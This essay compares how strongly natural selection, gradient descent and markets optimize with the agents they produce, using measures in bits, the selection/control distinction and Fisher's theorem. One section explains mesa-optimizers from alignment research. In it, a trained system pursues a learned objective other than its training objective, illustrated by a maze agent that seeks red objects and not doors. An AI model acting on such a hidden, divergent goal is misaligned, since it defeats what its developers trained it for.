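# Comparing the optimization power of selection processes and the agents they produce

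## Selection processes, agents, and the idea of optimization power

Optimization power is how strongly a process or an agent pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. Writers on artificial intelligence apply the idea to two different things, selection processes and agents. Selection processes, such as natural selection, the training of neural networks by gradient descent, and market competition, improve designs without foresight by generating or adjusting candidates and keeping what scores better. An agent chooses actions based on what it observes, to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Selection processes sometimes produce agents. Natural selection produced animals with brains, training produces AI systems that plan, and competition leaves behind firms whose managers forecast and budget.

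Natural selection seems, puzzlingly, to have produced agents that are more powerful optimizers than itself. Life on Earth is more than three billion years old, and natural selection took most of that time to produce any kind of brain, whereas people went from the first powered aircraft to electronic computers in about half a century. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

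Whether natural selection or a human programmer is the stronger optimizer depends on the scale used. The programmer is faster, but *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) also concedes that engineers could not yet build a butterfly, and its verdict that evolution is "stupid by human standards" rests on dividing results by the time and material spent. By results alone, natural selection is still ahead in places. It is also unclear what counts as the product of selection. A beaver builds dams but cannot work out how to build a hive, and what it learns is lost when it dies. Human designs accumulate through language and writing, and a nuclear power plant, as Yudkowsky told one reader, takes an economy and a history of science. Comparisons of natural selection with "the brain" are therefore often comparisons with many brains and their written knowledge.

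Such comparisons usually measure optimization power in bits. The number of bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of doing at least as well by chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example with eight possible outcomes, all equally likely if nobody intervenes. Someone who achieves the second best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good and chance would do as well a quarter of the time. The best outcome would score 3 bits. Each further bit halves the probability of doing as well by chance, so 20 bits corresponds to about one chance in a million. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of independent successes multiply while their bits add. For example, two independent 2-bit results have a joint probability of one in sixteen, or 4 bits.

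### How the selection processes work

Natural selection needs organisms that copy themselves, with differences among the copies that affect how many offspring each one leaves. Mutations (changes in the DNA) create new differences, and sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' genes into new combinations. Suppose a mutation turns one plant's leaves slightly further towards the light. The plant grows a little faster and sets a few more seeds, and many of its seedlings inherit the mutation. After enough generations, nearly every plant in the population carries it, and the next useful mutation arises among plants that already have this one. Mutations arise by chance, but which ones persist depends partly on how they affect reproduction. Useful mutations can therefore accumulate until they produce an organism as complex as a rabbit, which shaking a box of atoms would never do.

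The process is blind in that mutations arise whether or not they will help, and no stage of it predicts what a variant will do later. A mutation that makes a plant produce fewer seeds now will usually disappear, even if it would be very beneficial in a thousand generations.

Gradient descent works on a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network performs badly on the training examples. At each step the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the loss, and works backwards through the network to find a slope for every weight: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. (The backward calculation is called backpropagation.) Every weight then moves a short distance downhill:

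new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

Suppose a single weight *w* has a loss of (*w* − 3)² and the step size is 0.1. At *w* = 5 the slope is 4, so one step moves the weight to 4.6 and lowers the loss from 4 to 2.56. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once in this way, over many thousands of steps.

Gradient descent is also blind, since the slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood. The update rule doesn't predict where a thousand more steps will lead, or what the finished network will do once people use it. But it is less blind than mutation, because the slope gives a direction for each weight separately, while mutations are random and an organism's survival depends on its whole genome at once.

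A 2017 experiment by Salimans and colleagues, described in Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, gives some idea of how much it helps to know which changes improved a network. Their evolutionary method set thousands of slightly randomized networks to play Atari games and combined them according to their scores, without trying to find out which changes had helped. Methods that use backpropagation to adjust the weights behind each move needed only a third to a tenth as much play. Even these methods are crude, since in their simplest form they credit every move in a game that the network won. The figure comes from one set of video games. The gap is also one of degree, because a large population of mutants samples designs close to the current one, and the differences in their success give a rough estimate of the slope.

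In a market, the candidates are firms, which their founders start with different products, prices and methods. Customers choose whether to buy from them, and each firm ends the year with a profit or a loss. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe two ways losses could remove a firm: it eventually runs out of the retained earnings that fund its operations, or investors stop supplying the outside capital it depends on.

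The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that this sorting requires no foresight. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where traffic will continue, although no traveller planned anything. In a second example, wages rise and every employer says the firm will not adjust its workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the industry average still shifts towards less labour.

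Selection among firms is blind in the sense that it depends on realized profit, regardless of the reasoning or luck that produced it. Alchian did not deny that businesspeople plan.

Alchian proposed imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. The pairing of imitation with heredity is the doubtful one. Branwen points out that a bacterium's offspring is nearly indistinguishable from its parent, while a company's new division may share nothing of what made the company succeed, and that well-run companies do not fill every industry with copies of themselves. Bankruptcy also carries very little information, since it gives a single yes-or-no result for years of decisions. How faithfully companies copy success affects what a market can build. The Chicago travellers pass through a filter, a single round of sorting that can yield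 nothing better than the best candidate entering it. Natural selection could produce rabbits because each round started from the survivors of the last. Markets probably lie in between, since managers do copy one another's methods, if imperfectly.

### Being optimized and optimizing

The vocabulary for agents produced by a selection process comes mainly from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

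Their example of something that fails the test is a bottle cap. A cap keeps water in a bottle well, but it runs no search. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs and chose this one. Training similarly tunes image classifiers to make few errors, but they generally do no optimization of their own. Because the test concerns internal structure, a system's behaviour can't show whether it passes. One can always invent an objective that the behaviour maximizes, such as the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

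Training can also produce a network that does search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the one with the best predicted result. The selection process that produced the network, usually gradient descent, is then called the base optimizer, and the objective it selects for is the base objective. The network itself is called the mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is used as the opposite of *meta*), and the objective it pursues in its search is the mesa-objective. Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever the base optimizer happened to find that gave good results in training.

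Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a maze. Suppose a system is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. Searching for doors and searching for red objects score equally well. If the system is later put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate to the red objects as skilfully as it did to the doors. That would be a failure of inner alignment, which is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Whether the base objective captures what the programmers wanted is a separate question, called outer alignment. The paper also likens natural selection to a base optimizer and human brains to mesa-optimizers, but cautions in a footnote that the analogy will not stand up to intense scrutiny.

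### Selection and control

By this definition, neither a thermostat nor a plant is an optimizer, although both respond to what they sense in ways that bring about particular results. The alignment researcher Abram Demski thought the definition covered only half the subject (*Selection vs Control*, 2019).

Demski's example of selection is simulated annealing, a computer method that builds a candidate solution, scores it, alters it and tries again. It can construct any candidate in the search space and gets a direct score for each one it tries. A candidate's score does not depend on which candidates came earlier, and only the final output matters. The example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors, moves its fins and flies one path. It cannot fly a second path and keep the better one, and each turn changes which turns it can make next. A later post, *Control vs Selection*,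 describes a hypothetical device that would solve the missile's problem by selection, teleporting its user to any point in space and back until one trip found the target.

The difference affects how optimization power can be measured. A selection method has an explicit space of candidates and an explicit scoring rule, so anyone can compare its output with a candidate drawn at random. Demski calls this situation fairly objective, but considers measurement "very subjective" for a controller. The missile flew only one path, so someone has to define the counterfactual paths to compare it with. It is not obvious whether the baseline should be a missile that flies straight, tumbles at random, or is never launched. The controller may not even represent a goal, in which case the observer has to infer or choose one.

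Demski then asks when a controller becomes an agent. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or moving parts. A thermostat corrects the temperature when its reading is off. Plants are like very complicated thermostats, with no target written down inside them. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is but compute its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. Chess programs compare many alternatives, and "agent" seems clearly the right word for them. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before this stage, and that someone might invent a measure of "control power" on which bottle caps score very low and thermostat-like systems score high, whether or not they search.

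Someone who co-wrote the mesa-optimization paper replied in the comments on Demski's post. The group had focused on search because a system that searches should keep finding outputs that suit its objective even when its input is very unfamiliar, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The commenter had fairly low confidence in this, and acknowledged that behaviour is what causes the harm and that the group had found no workable definition based on behaviour alone. This is a substantial concession, because the search-based definition will miss any controller that competently pursues a wrong goal in new surroundings without searching.

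The border between selection and control is also not sharp, and Demski tries several ways of drawing it. One is whether feedback is perfect, but gradient descent is selection with noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another is whether the available options are independent of earlier choices. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with fixed odds can try any machine at any time, and no pull alters the next, but this is still a control problem because every pull wins or loses real money. The best candidate is whether only the end result counts or every result along the way. That criterion would classify natural selection as control, because organisms live and die throughout, but Demski regards it as obviously a case of selection.

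### Searching the map and searching the territory

John Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, proposed drawing the line instead according to where the things being compared are. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile that does not exceed a reference weight. Search in the territory means taking the rocks one at a time, using a balance to discard any that outweighs the reference, and keeping the heaviest of the rest so far. Search in a map means weighing every rock, entering the masses in a spreadsheet, going through the list to find the winner, and then fetching that rock. The comparison follows the same steps in both cases, but is made between rocks in the first and numbers in the second.

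A map takes work to make and adds sources of error, since the scale may drift or the searcher may fetch the wrong rock. But the searcher can make the map before knowing the task and then reuse it. The same spreadsheet will also find the lightest rock, or a set of rocks with a given total weight. Wentworth thinks this is why search in a map seems the more powerful of the two, and closer to what agents do. A balance needs no map and relies on fewer assumptions. Similarly, many feedback controllers work well with a faulty model of what they control.

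Wentworth thinks this is usually the distinction Demski was after, arguing that alternatives to what happened exist only in a model. Some readers doubted that it was a distinction at all. One objected that a map is also physical, so the only difference is where the information is stored.

| Case | Selection or control? | Map or territory? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Selection, with every result counting along the way | Territory |
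| Gradient descent | Selection | Some of each |
| Market competition | Selection among firms, at real cost | Territory, with maps inside the firms |
| Thermostat | Control | Territory |
| Chess program | Control over the game, selection within each move | Map |
| Human planner | Selection among plans, control in carrying one out | Map first, then territory |

The thermostat is the easiest example to place, and natural selection is the hardest. One reader compared natural selection with Demski's list of features and found that it meets the criterion of direct feedback and little else. It can only modify designs that already exist. An organism's fitness depends on what evolved before, since other organisms make up much of its environment. There is also no final output, only the current population. Wentworth notes that the set of all DNA sequences is a search space that we define, and that natural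 selection has only ever sampled a tiny part of it. Natural selection belongs with simulated annealing under Demski's distinction and with the thermostat under Wentworth's.

Gradient descent fits the description of selection well as long as people use only the finished network. If the network keeps learning while it serves customers, each bad update does some harm, and the process becomes control. Whether gradient descent searches a map depends on what counts as the territory. It adjusts a real network and measures its real outputs, but it does so using stored examples or, for a robot, perhaps a physics simulation, and these stand in for the world where the network will work.

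Markets mix the two kinds of search differently. Competition tests real firms with real money, so the outer process is search in the territory. Inside the firms, people and software search in maps, and Amazon's logistics algorithms are one of Wentworth's standard examples of this. Branwen describes two nested levels, with a slow outer test that is hard to game and fast inner methods that may optimize for the wrong thing.

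The chess program and the human planner are difficult cases because each does both jobs. An architect who compares ten blueprints and builds one house can easily discard a bad design on paper, but can't undo decisions on the building site. We can measure how well the architect chooses among the blueprints and, separately, how good the house turns out to be. If the drawings are wrong about the soil, the best design on paper can still produce a bad house. This problem is harder to see in chess because the program represents the rules perfectly, though it may misjudge a position.

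Demski ends by wondering whether selection and control are two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. If so, either analysis can be applied to natural selection or to an engineer, but a comparison must apply the same one to both. It is easy to mistakenly compare the rarity of a working eye among all possible arrangements of tissue with the rarity of an engineer's finished bridge among all the ways the year could have gone. Both can be measured in bits, but they are fractions of different spaces, so the larger number does not show which optimizer is stronger. A fair comparison would give both a common task, such as producing a wing that lifts a given weight, and judge the results against the same baseline.

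## What natural selection, gradient descent and markets can be said to optimize

A score in bits depends on a ranking of outcomes, since it measures how much of the default lies at or above the outcome achieved. An engineer who sets out to build the lightest bridge that will carry a lorry has a ranking before the work starts, but nobody wrote one down for natural selection or the market. The score is meaningful only if someone could have stated the ranking beforehand. Otherwise, an observer could wait to see what happens and rank that outcome first, which would give even a landslide a high score for where its rocks end up.

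### Natural selection and fitness

The obvious ranking for natural selection is by fitness, and in 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher seemed to have proved that this ranking was correct. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection" equates the rate at which fitness increases with the genetic variance in fitness. Variance cannot be negative because it is an average of squares, so the theorem appears to mean that selection never lowers a population's average fitness.

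Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, uses a simple model to separate what is true here from what is not. A population contains several types of organism, each with a share *p* of the total and a fitness *f*, meaning its growth rate per head. A type's share changes at the rate *p* × (*f* − mean fitness), so types that are fitter than average spread. The mean itself can change for two reasons, because the shares shift or because the types' own fitnesses do:

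change in mean fitness = variance in fitness + average change in the types' fitnesses

If the fitnesses are constant, the last term is zero and mean fitness rises whenever some types are fitter than others. But an organism's fitness often depends on which other types are around. The last term can then be negative and large enough to outweigh the variance.

Natural selection can lower mean fitness, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation. Organisms meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. If these payoffs are growth rates and *x* is the share of defectors, a cooperator's average fitness is 3 − 3*x* and a defector's is 5 − 4*x*. The defector's advantage, 2 − *x*, is positive in every mix, so defectors always spread.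 Mean fitness is 3 − *x* − *x*², which falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects.

| Share of defectors | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness | Variance | Average change in fitnesses | Net change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 | +0.32 | −0.53 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | +0.56 | −1.31 | −0.75 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 | +0.11 | −0.39 | −0.28 |

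In every row, Fisher's variance is positive and mean fitness falls. Baez says that variance in fitness causes change, but not necessarily progress. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Harper 2009) recovers Fisher's traditional result for fitness landscapes that are linear and symmetric. In a game like this one, symmetry means that both players in an encounter always get the same payoff. The prisoner's dilemma isn't symmetric in this sense because one player can get 5 while the other gets nothing.

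The choice of ranking can reverse the sign of the measured optimization. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair (2023) measures the optimization between two states as the difference between their scores in bits, which is negative if the system moves down the ranking. Suppose every mix of cooperators and defectors is equally likely by default, and selection takes the population from 1% defectors to 99%. If mixes are ranked by mean fitness, only one in a hundred is at least as good as the starting point, so that point scores 6.6 bits. The end point scores almost zero, so the optimization is about -6.6 bits. If mixes are ranked by the share of defectors instead, the same change counts as about +6.6 bits.

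### Does selection maximize anything?

In 1972 the geneticist George Price proposed an interpretation of Fisher's theorem that makes it exactly true. On this interpretation, the theorem covers only the part of the change in fitness that comes from changing gene frequencies, with the average effect of each gene held at its starting value. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch argues against attributing this part to natural selection and the rest to the environment, because selection changes gene frequencies and thereby often changes the average effects too. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested in 2008 that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment, where "environment" includes all the other genes. Birch replies that selection can't act in such an environment when fitness depends on gene frequencies, because selection changes those frequencies,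 as it does when defectors spread in a prisoner's dilemma.

The same problem arises outside games. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran constructed a model in which an organism's fitness depends on two genes together. Mean fitness falls in this model, even though no type's fitness depends on how common it is, because sexual reproduction breaks up good combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm the offspring. Other models settle at a stable point where fitness is at a minimum.

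Many biologists who study behaviour have a different claim in mind: that individual organisms end up acting as if each were trying to maximize its own fitness. This claim fits the prisoner's dilemma much better. A lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 where a defector gets 1, so when all defect, each is doing the best it can given what the others do. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it holds here even though mean fitness is at its lowest.

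In his Formal Darwinism project, the biologist Alan Grafen tries to give this claim a mathematical basis. He borrows the idea of an optimization programme from economics, where it means a set of available options and a quantity to maximize. Here the options are phenotypes (an organism's traits and behaviour) and the quantity is expected fitness relative to the population. Grafen proved that every individual has the best available phenotype if and only if no fitness differences remain for selection to act on and no available alternative would spread if it appeared. When individuals differ in fitness, gene frequencies change according to how strongly each gene is associated with fitness.

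The proofs assume that there are no mutations and that fitness does not depend on how common each type is, so they do not cover the prisoner's dilemma. A later version covers social behaviour by using inclusive fitness, which also counts effects on relatives, but it keeps the second assumption. In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte are broadly sympathetic to the project's aims and find it reasonable to start from optimization programmes, though they have some queries.

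Birch's main objection is that a population with nothing left to select may still be unstable. Suppose the best phenotype requires one copy each of genes A and B, and every individual has both. After random mating, only half of the next generation will be AB. A quarter will be AA and a quarter BB, and both are worse. Conversely, a population can be stable even though many of its members lack the best phenotype. This can happen with the sickle-cell gene, because one copy protects against malaria and two cause anaemia.

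The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before a final stop at a Nash equilibrium. Genetic details determine the temporary stops, and mutations eventually let the population move on. Birch accepts that this could happen but points out that it requires an environment that stays the same for long enough and genes that are flexible enough, which theory alone cannot guarantee. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, and then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

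Fitness in the present mix of variants is not a general objective, but it is enough for some comparisons. Anyone who knows the payoffs can predict that defectors will spread, so observers can identify the fitter variant in advance. This kind of fitness ranks variants within one population at one time, and the ranking can change as the population does. It does not measure whether a population of defectors is a better outcome than a population of cooperators. A shared task, such as building a wing, provides a narrower ranking, but it is a fair test of natural selection only if lifting more weight helped the ancestors reproduce.

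### Gradient descent and its loss

Gradient descent looks much simpler because the programmers write the ranking down as a loss, which anyone can compute even for a network that did not arise during training. But the loss still leaves open much about what gradient descent can be said to optimize.

Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. Its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a correct output of 2, so the loss is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)². Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 has a loss of zero, and the starting weights determine which of these pairs gradient descent reaches. The slope is the same for both weights, so each step changes them by equal amounts. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while training that starts from (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5). Given a new example with inputs 1 and 0, the first network outputs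 1 and the second outputs 1.5.

In this small case, gradient descent breaks the tie by finding the perfect solution nearest to where it started. This rule follows from the method, so one could write down the ranking in advance. For a large network, the equivalent rule is much harder to work out, and it depends on the architecture and the details of training as well as the starting weights. Yet it can matter more than the loss. In the maze with red doors, a system that seeks doors and one that seeks red objects were tied, and whatever broke the tie determined what the system would do when the doors were blue. A score based on training loss would give both systems the same number of bits.

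In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its own actions, the target can also change during training. Some methods train a network to predict the total reward still to come, and use its own prediction for the next situation as part of the target. If a move earns 1 point and the network predicts 4 more from the next position, the target is 5. If later training raises the prediction for that position to 6, the target becomes 7. A falling loss may then mean only that the predictions agree better with one another. The total reward still gives a fixed ranking if the environment is fixed, but not when a system trains against copies of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, playing paper is best against a system that favours rock, and worst once the copies have learned to play scissors. Fitness poses the same problem because it also depends on the current population.

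### Markets, profit and survival

Firms also have an explicit score, profit, but Alchian argued that they need only positive profits to survive, not maximum ones. A firm has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. Long survival doesn't necessarily indicate skill either. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

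Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote in their survey. He thought that natural selection among firms helps justify assuming that firms maximize profits, because this assumption sums up what a firm needs to do to survive. The later work in the survey supports him only under restrictive conditions. In a model by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, with fixed prices and one technology open to all, profit maximizers come to dominate because their retained earnings grow fastest. But Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found that when profits are random, the rules that maximize expected profit differ from those that maximize the chance of surviving. A firm that serves its owners best pays out dividends, which limits its reserves, and a run of losses eventually bankrupts it.

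As capital moves between firms, prices also change, which changes how the firms rank by profitability. Blume and Easley showed that in such an economy inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, and the process may never stabilize.

Economists have made similar arguments about investors. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that, all else equal, the market selects traders with accurate beliefs when markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet separately on every possible future state of the world. The theorem also requires that the economy's total consumption stay within bounds.

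*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) uses a small example to show how the selection happens. In each period, either state A or state B occurs. All traders save the same fraction of their wealth and divide the savings between bets on A and B in proportion to the probabilities they assign to the two states. The price of a bet on a state is the average of the probabilities that traders assign to it, weighted by their wealth.

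Suppose A and B are equally likely. One trader believes this, another thinks A has a probability of 0.6, and they start with equal wealth. A bet that pays 1 if A happens then costs 0.55. The ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's falls by a sixth when A happens and rises by a quarter when B happens. After one A and one B, the accurate trader is about 4% ahead, and over many periods ends up with nearly all the wealth. If nobody has accurate beliefs, the trader closest to the truth ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price settles at that trader's mistaken belief.

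Accuracy is only part of what the market selects for. The general formula gives each trader a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − KL divergence of the trader's beliefs from the truth

A trader's discount factor measures patience: it is the weight the trader puts on consumption next period compared with now. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually loses everything. The trader who believed 0.6 has a divergence of about 0.020. If that trader has a discount factor of 0.98 and the accurate trader has one of 0.95, their indices are about −0.041 and −0.051. The more patient trader therefore takes over the market despite having the wrong beliefs, and prices stay wrong.

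If markets are incomplete, even this ranking can fail. Irrational optimists may bid up an asset's price so far that rational traders prefer to consume more now and save less. This is the best choice by the rational traders' own standards, but they save too little to survive. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) adds that selection for accurate beliefs can also fail when consumption grows too quickly. A trader's attitude to risk has no effect on survival in the original theorem, but *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that it does in an economy of very many tiny traders. The market therefore ranks traders by their capacity to accumulate wealth under particular rules. An economist can sometimes calculate this ranking in advance, but it can differ from a ranking by accuracy or by how well the traders' lives go.

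### Orderings, utilities and trivial objectives

Natural selection, gradient descent and markets can optimize without representing what they rank. Altair argues that optimization requires only an ordering of states from worse to better and a system that moves up it. An agent also needs utilities, numbers for how much better one state is than another, because it has to choose between actions with uncertain results.

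In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair gives an example with five states ranked A, B, C, D, E from worst to best. One action offers a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another offers a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering alone does not determine which action is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected value of 2.4. Without changing the ordering, raising the value of E to 5 makes the second action better, and lowering the value of A to −5 instead makes the first one better. Altair thinks that gradient descent and natural selection never face this choice, since gradient descent just goes downhill and natural selection generates mutations, some of which die. But Altair does not rule out that someone could describe them as maximizing an expected utility.

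The doubt is justified for gradient descent. It adds up losses over many training examples, so it will accept a change that makes one example worse by 5 if nine others each improve by 1. Ranking the results on each example would not show whether that change is an improvement overall. Rankings also make it hard to score a whole history. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* observes that ranks cannot be added across time, which leaves only options such as the median or the worst moment.

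A more basic objection is that every system has a utility function if trivial ones count, as in the bottle cap example. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised this objection to Altair's distinction. It also applies to orderings, as the landslide example shows.

Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) answers with an analogy to coin tosses. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row, and the same chance of producing any other particular sequence of twenty. We suspect a trick only when we see all heads, because a coin that always lands heads is a simple hypothesis. A coin built to produce one specific jumble of heads and tails is a complex hypothesis, and its low prior probability cancels out the apparent evidence. Altair measures this complexity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that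 produces a given result. An ordering that one can state only by spelling out the final state in full therefore doesn't count as evidence of optimization.

This rules out the landslide but not every suspect ordering, since "more defectors is better" is also very short. A test that works better here, which Altair also mentions, is to change the environment and see whether the process still moves up the same ordering. Suppose a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 instead of 5. When defectors are rare, cooperators now earn nearly 3 and defectors about 2, so the defectors die out. Natural selection was therefore pushing towards whichever of the types present grew fastest, not towards defection as such.

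## Measuring power by how improbable the outcome is

The bits in the earlier examples come from a measure that Yudkowsky set out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The original version simply counts outcomes, and the fraction that do at least as well is often absurdly small. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to match Shakespeare. The formula is:

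bits = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of all outcomes)

Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which they rarely are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default distribution, the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimizer were absent or did nothing:

outcome bits = −log₂ (probability that the default does at least as well)

The formulas agree when the default makes every outcome equally likely, as in the earlier example where the second best of eight outcomes scored 2 bits. If the default gave the best two outcomes a combined chance of only one in 64, the same outcome would score 6 bits. An action with an uncertain result scores the probability-weighted average of the bits for its possible outcomes.

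The score measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed no optimizer was present. Yudkowsky infers that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence of an optimizer, but a commenter gave a counterexample. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The score compares the result only with chance, but the evidence also depends on what an optimizer would have achieved.

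### Three ways to open a lock

A lock with twenty switches, each either up or down, has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible codes, and only one opens it. If the default is that somebody sets the switches once at random, opening the lock scores 20 bits.

A blind guesser who never repeats a code needs about 524,000 attempts on average. A picker who hears a click whenever a switch moves into its correct position only has to test twenty switches, one at a time. Someone who finds the code on a slip of paper enters it once. All three score 20 bits, because the formula depends only on the final outcome and the default, not on the number of attempts, the time they took, or the method.

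Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised this objection in the comments on *Optimization*. A tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if the space has a helpful structure, such as a slope that leads to the target, while even a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find without such structure. If the lock had 2,000 switches, opening it would score 2,000 bits. The blind guesser would never finish, but the picker would have only a hundred times as much work.

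*How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) drew a similar objection from a reader. One program has to find the number that gives a required total when added to a known number, which takes only subtraction. Another has to find values that make a long logical formula true, which can take an enormous search. If a random answer is equally likely to be right in both problems, the two programs get the same number of bits.

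Yudkowsky answered Legg that the difficulty of a problem, the power exerted in solving it and the intelligence used are separate quantities, and that bits measure only the power. What seems trivial depends on how capable the solver already is. Legg replied that Yudkowsky had offered the measure as a way to quantify the power of a mind, and that very simple programs on modest hardware could get massive scores. Legg's reply is a good one, because we can't tell from a score of 20 bits on one lock whether the same person could open a different lock. The picker and the reader of the slip would fare very differently on a lock that makes no sound. Yudkowsky's own measure of intelligence divides power by the resources spent, which would at least distinguish the guesser from the other two.

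Armstrong defended the measure by noting that the time a method takes can affect the outcome. Suppose a guard returns in an hour and the guesser can try one code every two seconds. The guesser can then try 1,800 codes and has a 0.17% chance of success. Failure scores zero, so the guesser averages about 0.03 bits, while the picker still gets 20. A critic in the discussion largely accepted this, but said that someone then has to specify the deadline, since an exhaustive search lasting ten minutes and one lasting ten years would get different scores.

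The default can also include many attempts. If it tries 524,288 different random codes instead of one, it opens the lock half the time, so opening the lock is worth only 1 bit. This matters for natural selection, which has acted on an immense number of organisms over billions of years. If we compare an eye with a single random arrangement of tissue, we credit natural selection with everything those attempts achieved. A stricter default would keep all the organisms and mutations but make survival independent of fitness. The bits would then measure only what selection added to random change.

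### The ranking, the outcomes and the default

Even a clear ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Armstrong remarked that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. A commenter gave an example in which solutions have values from 0 to 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. The commenter attributed this to the problem, which leaves little room for improvement. That seems right, but it means that two optimizers may differ by many bits and achieve almost equally good results.

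The choice of which outcomes to count can change the score even more. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would produce a car, so the Corolla's score is extremely high if every arrangement counts. If only working vehicles made of the same atoms count, its score is much lower, though it still serves a human driver better than most of them. Compared only with other cars on sale, it may score one or two bits.

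Counting also gives credit for avoiding outcomes that could never have happened. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a ranking with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top, followed by a huge number of ways to break them. Anything would then count as an extremely powerful optimizer. Similarly, adding eight impossible outcomes to the bottom of the list of eight raises the score for reaching the second-best outcome from 2 bits to 3. A default distribution solves this by giving impossible outcomes no probability, but someone then has to justify the probabilities of all the others.

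In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair illustrates this with space probes that land on a planet hidden by fog, then roll a long way and gather in clusters because the surface is covered in craters. An observer who expected each probe to stay near its landing place would credit the system with many bits, while one who knew about the craters would credit it with almost none, because they would expect the probes to roll to the bottom.

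People may also build their own abilities into the default without noticing. Yudkowsky observes that people aren't impressed by a solution most adults would consider obvious, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it. They are measuring from an ordinary human's performance, not from random noise. He thought this was one reason many people in 2008 said AI had made no progress. The programs of the time did much better than chance, but on many tasks their solutions were worse than the ones people considered obvious.

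Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected to the measure using an example with two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons seem equally hard to press, yet if we count all possible states of the world, the first scores vastly more bits. Most of the difference disappears if the default is that someone presses a button at random. Each result then has a probability of one half, so the best world scores 1 bit, and the taco scores 0 because both results are at least as good as a taco.

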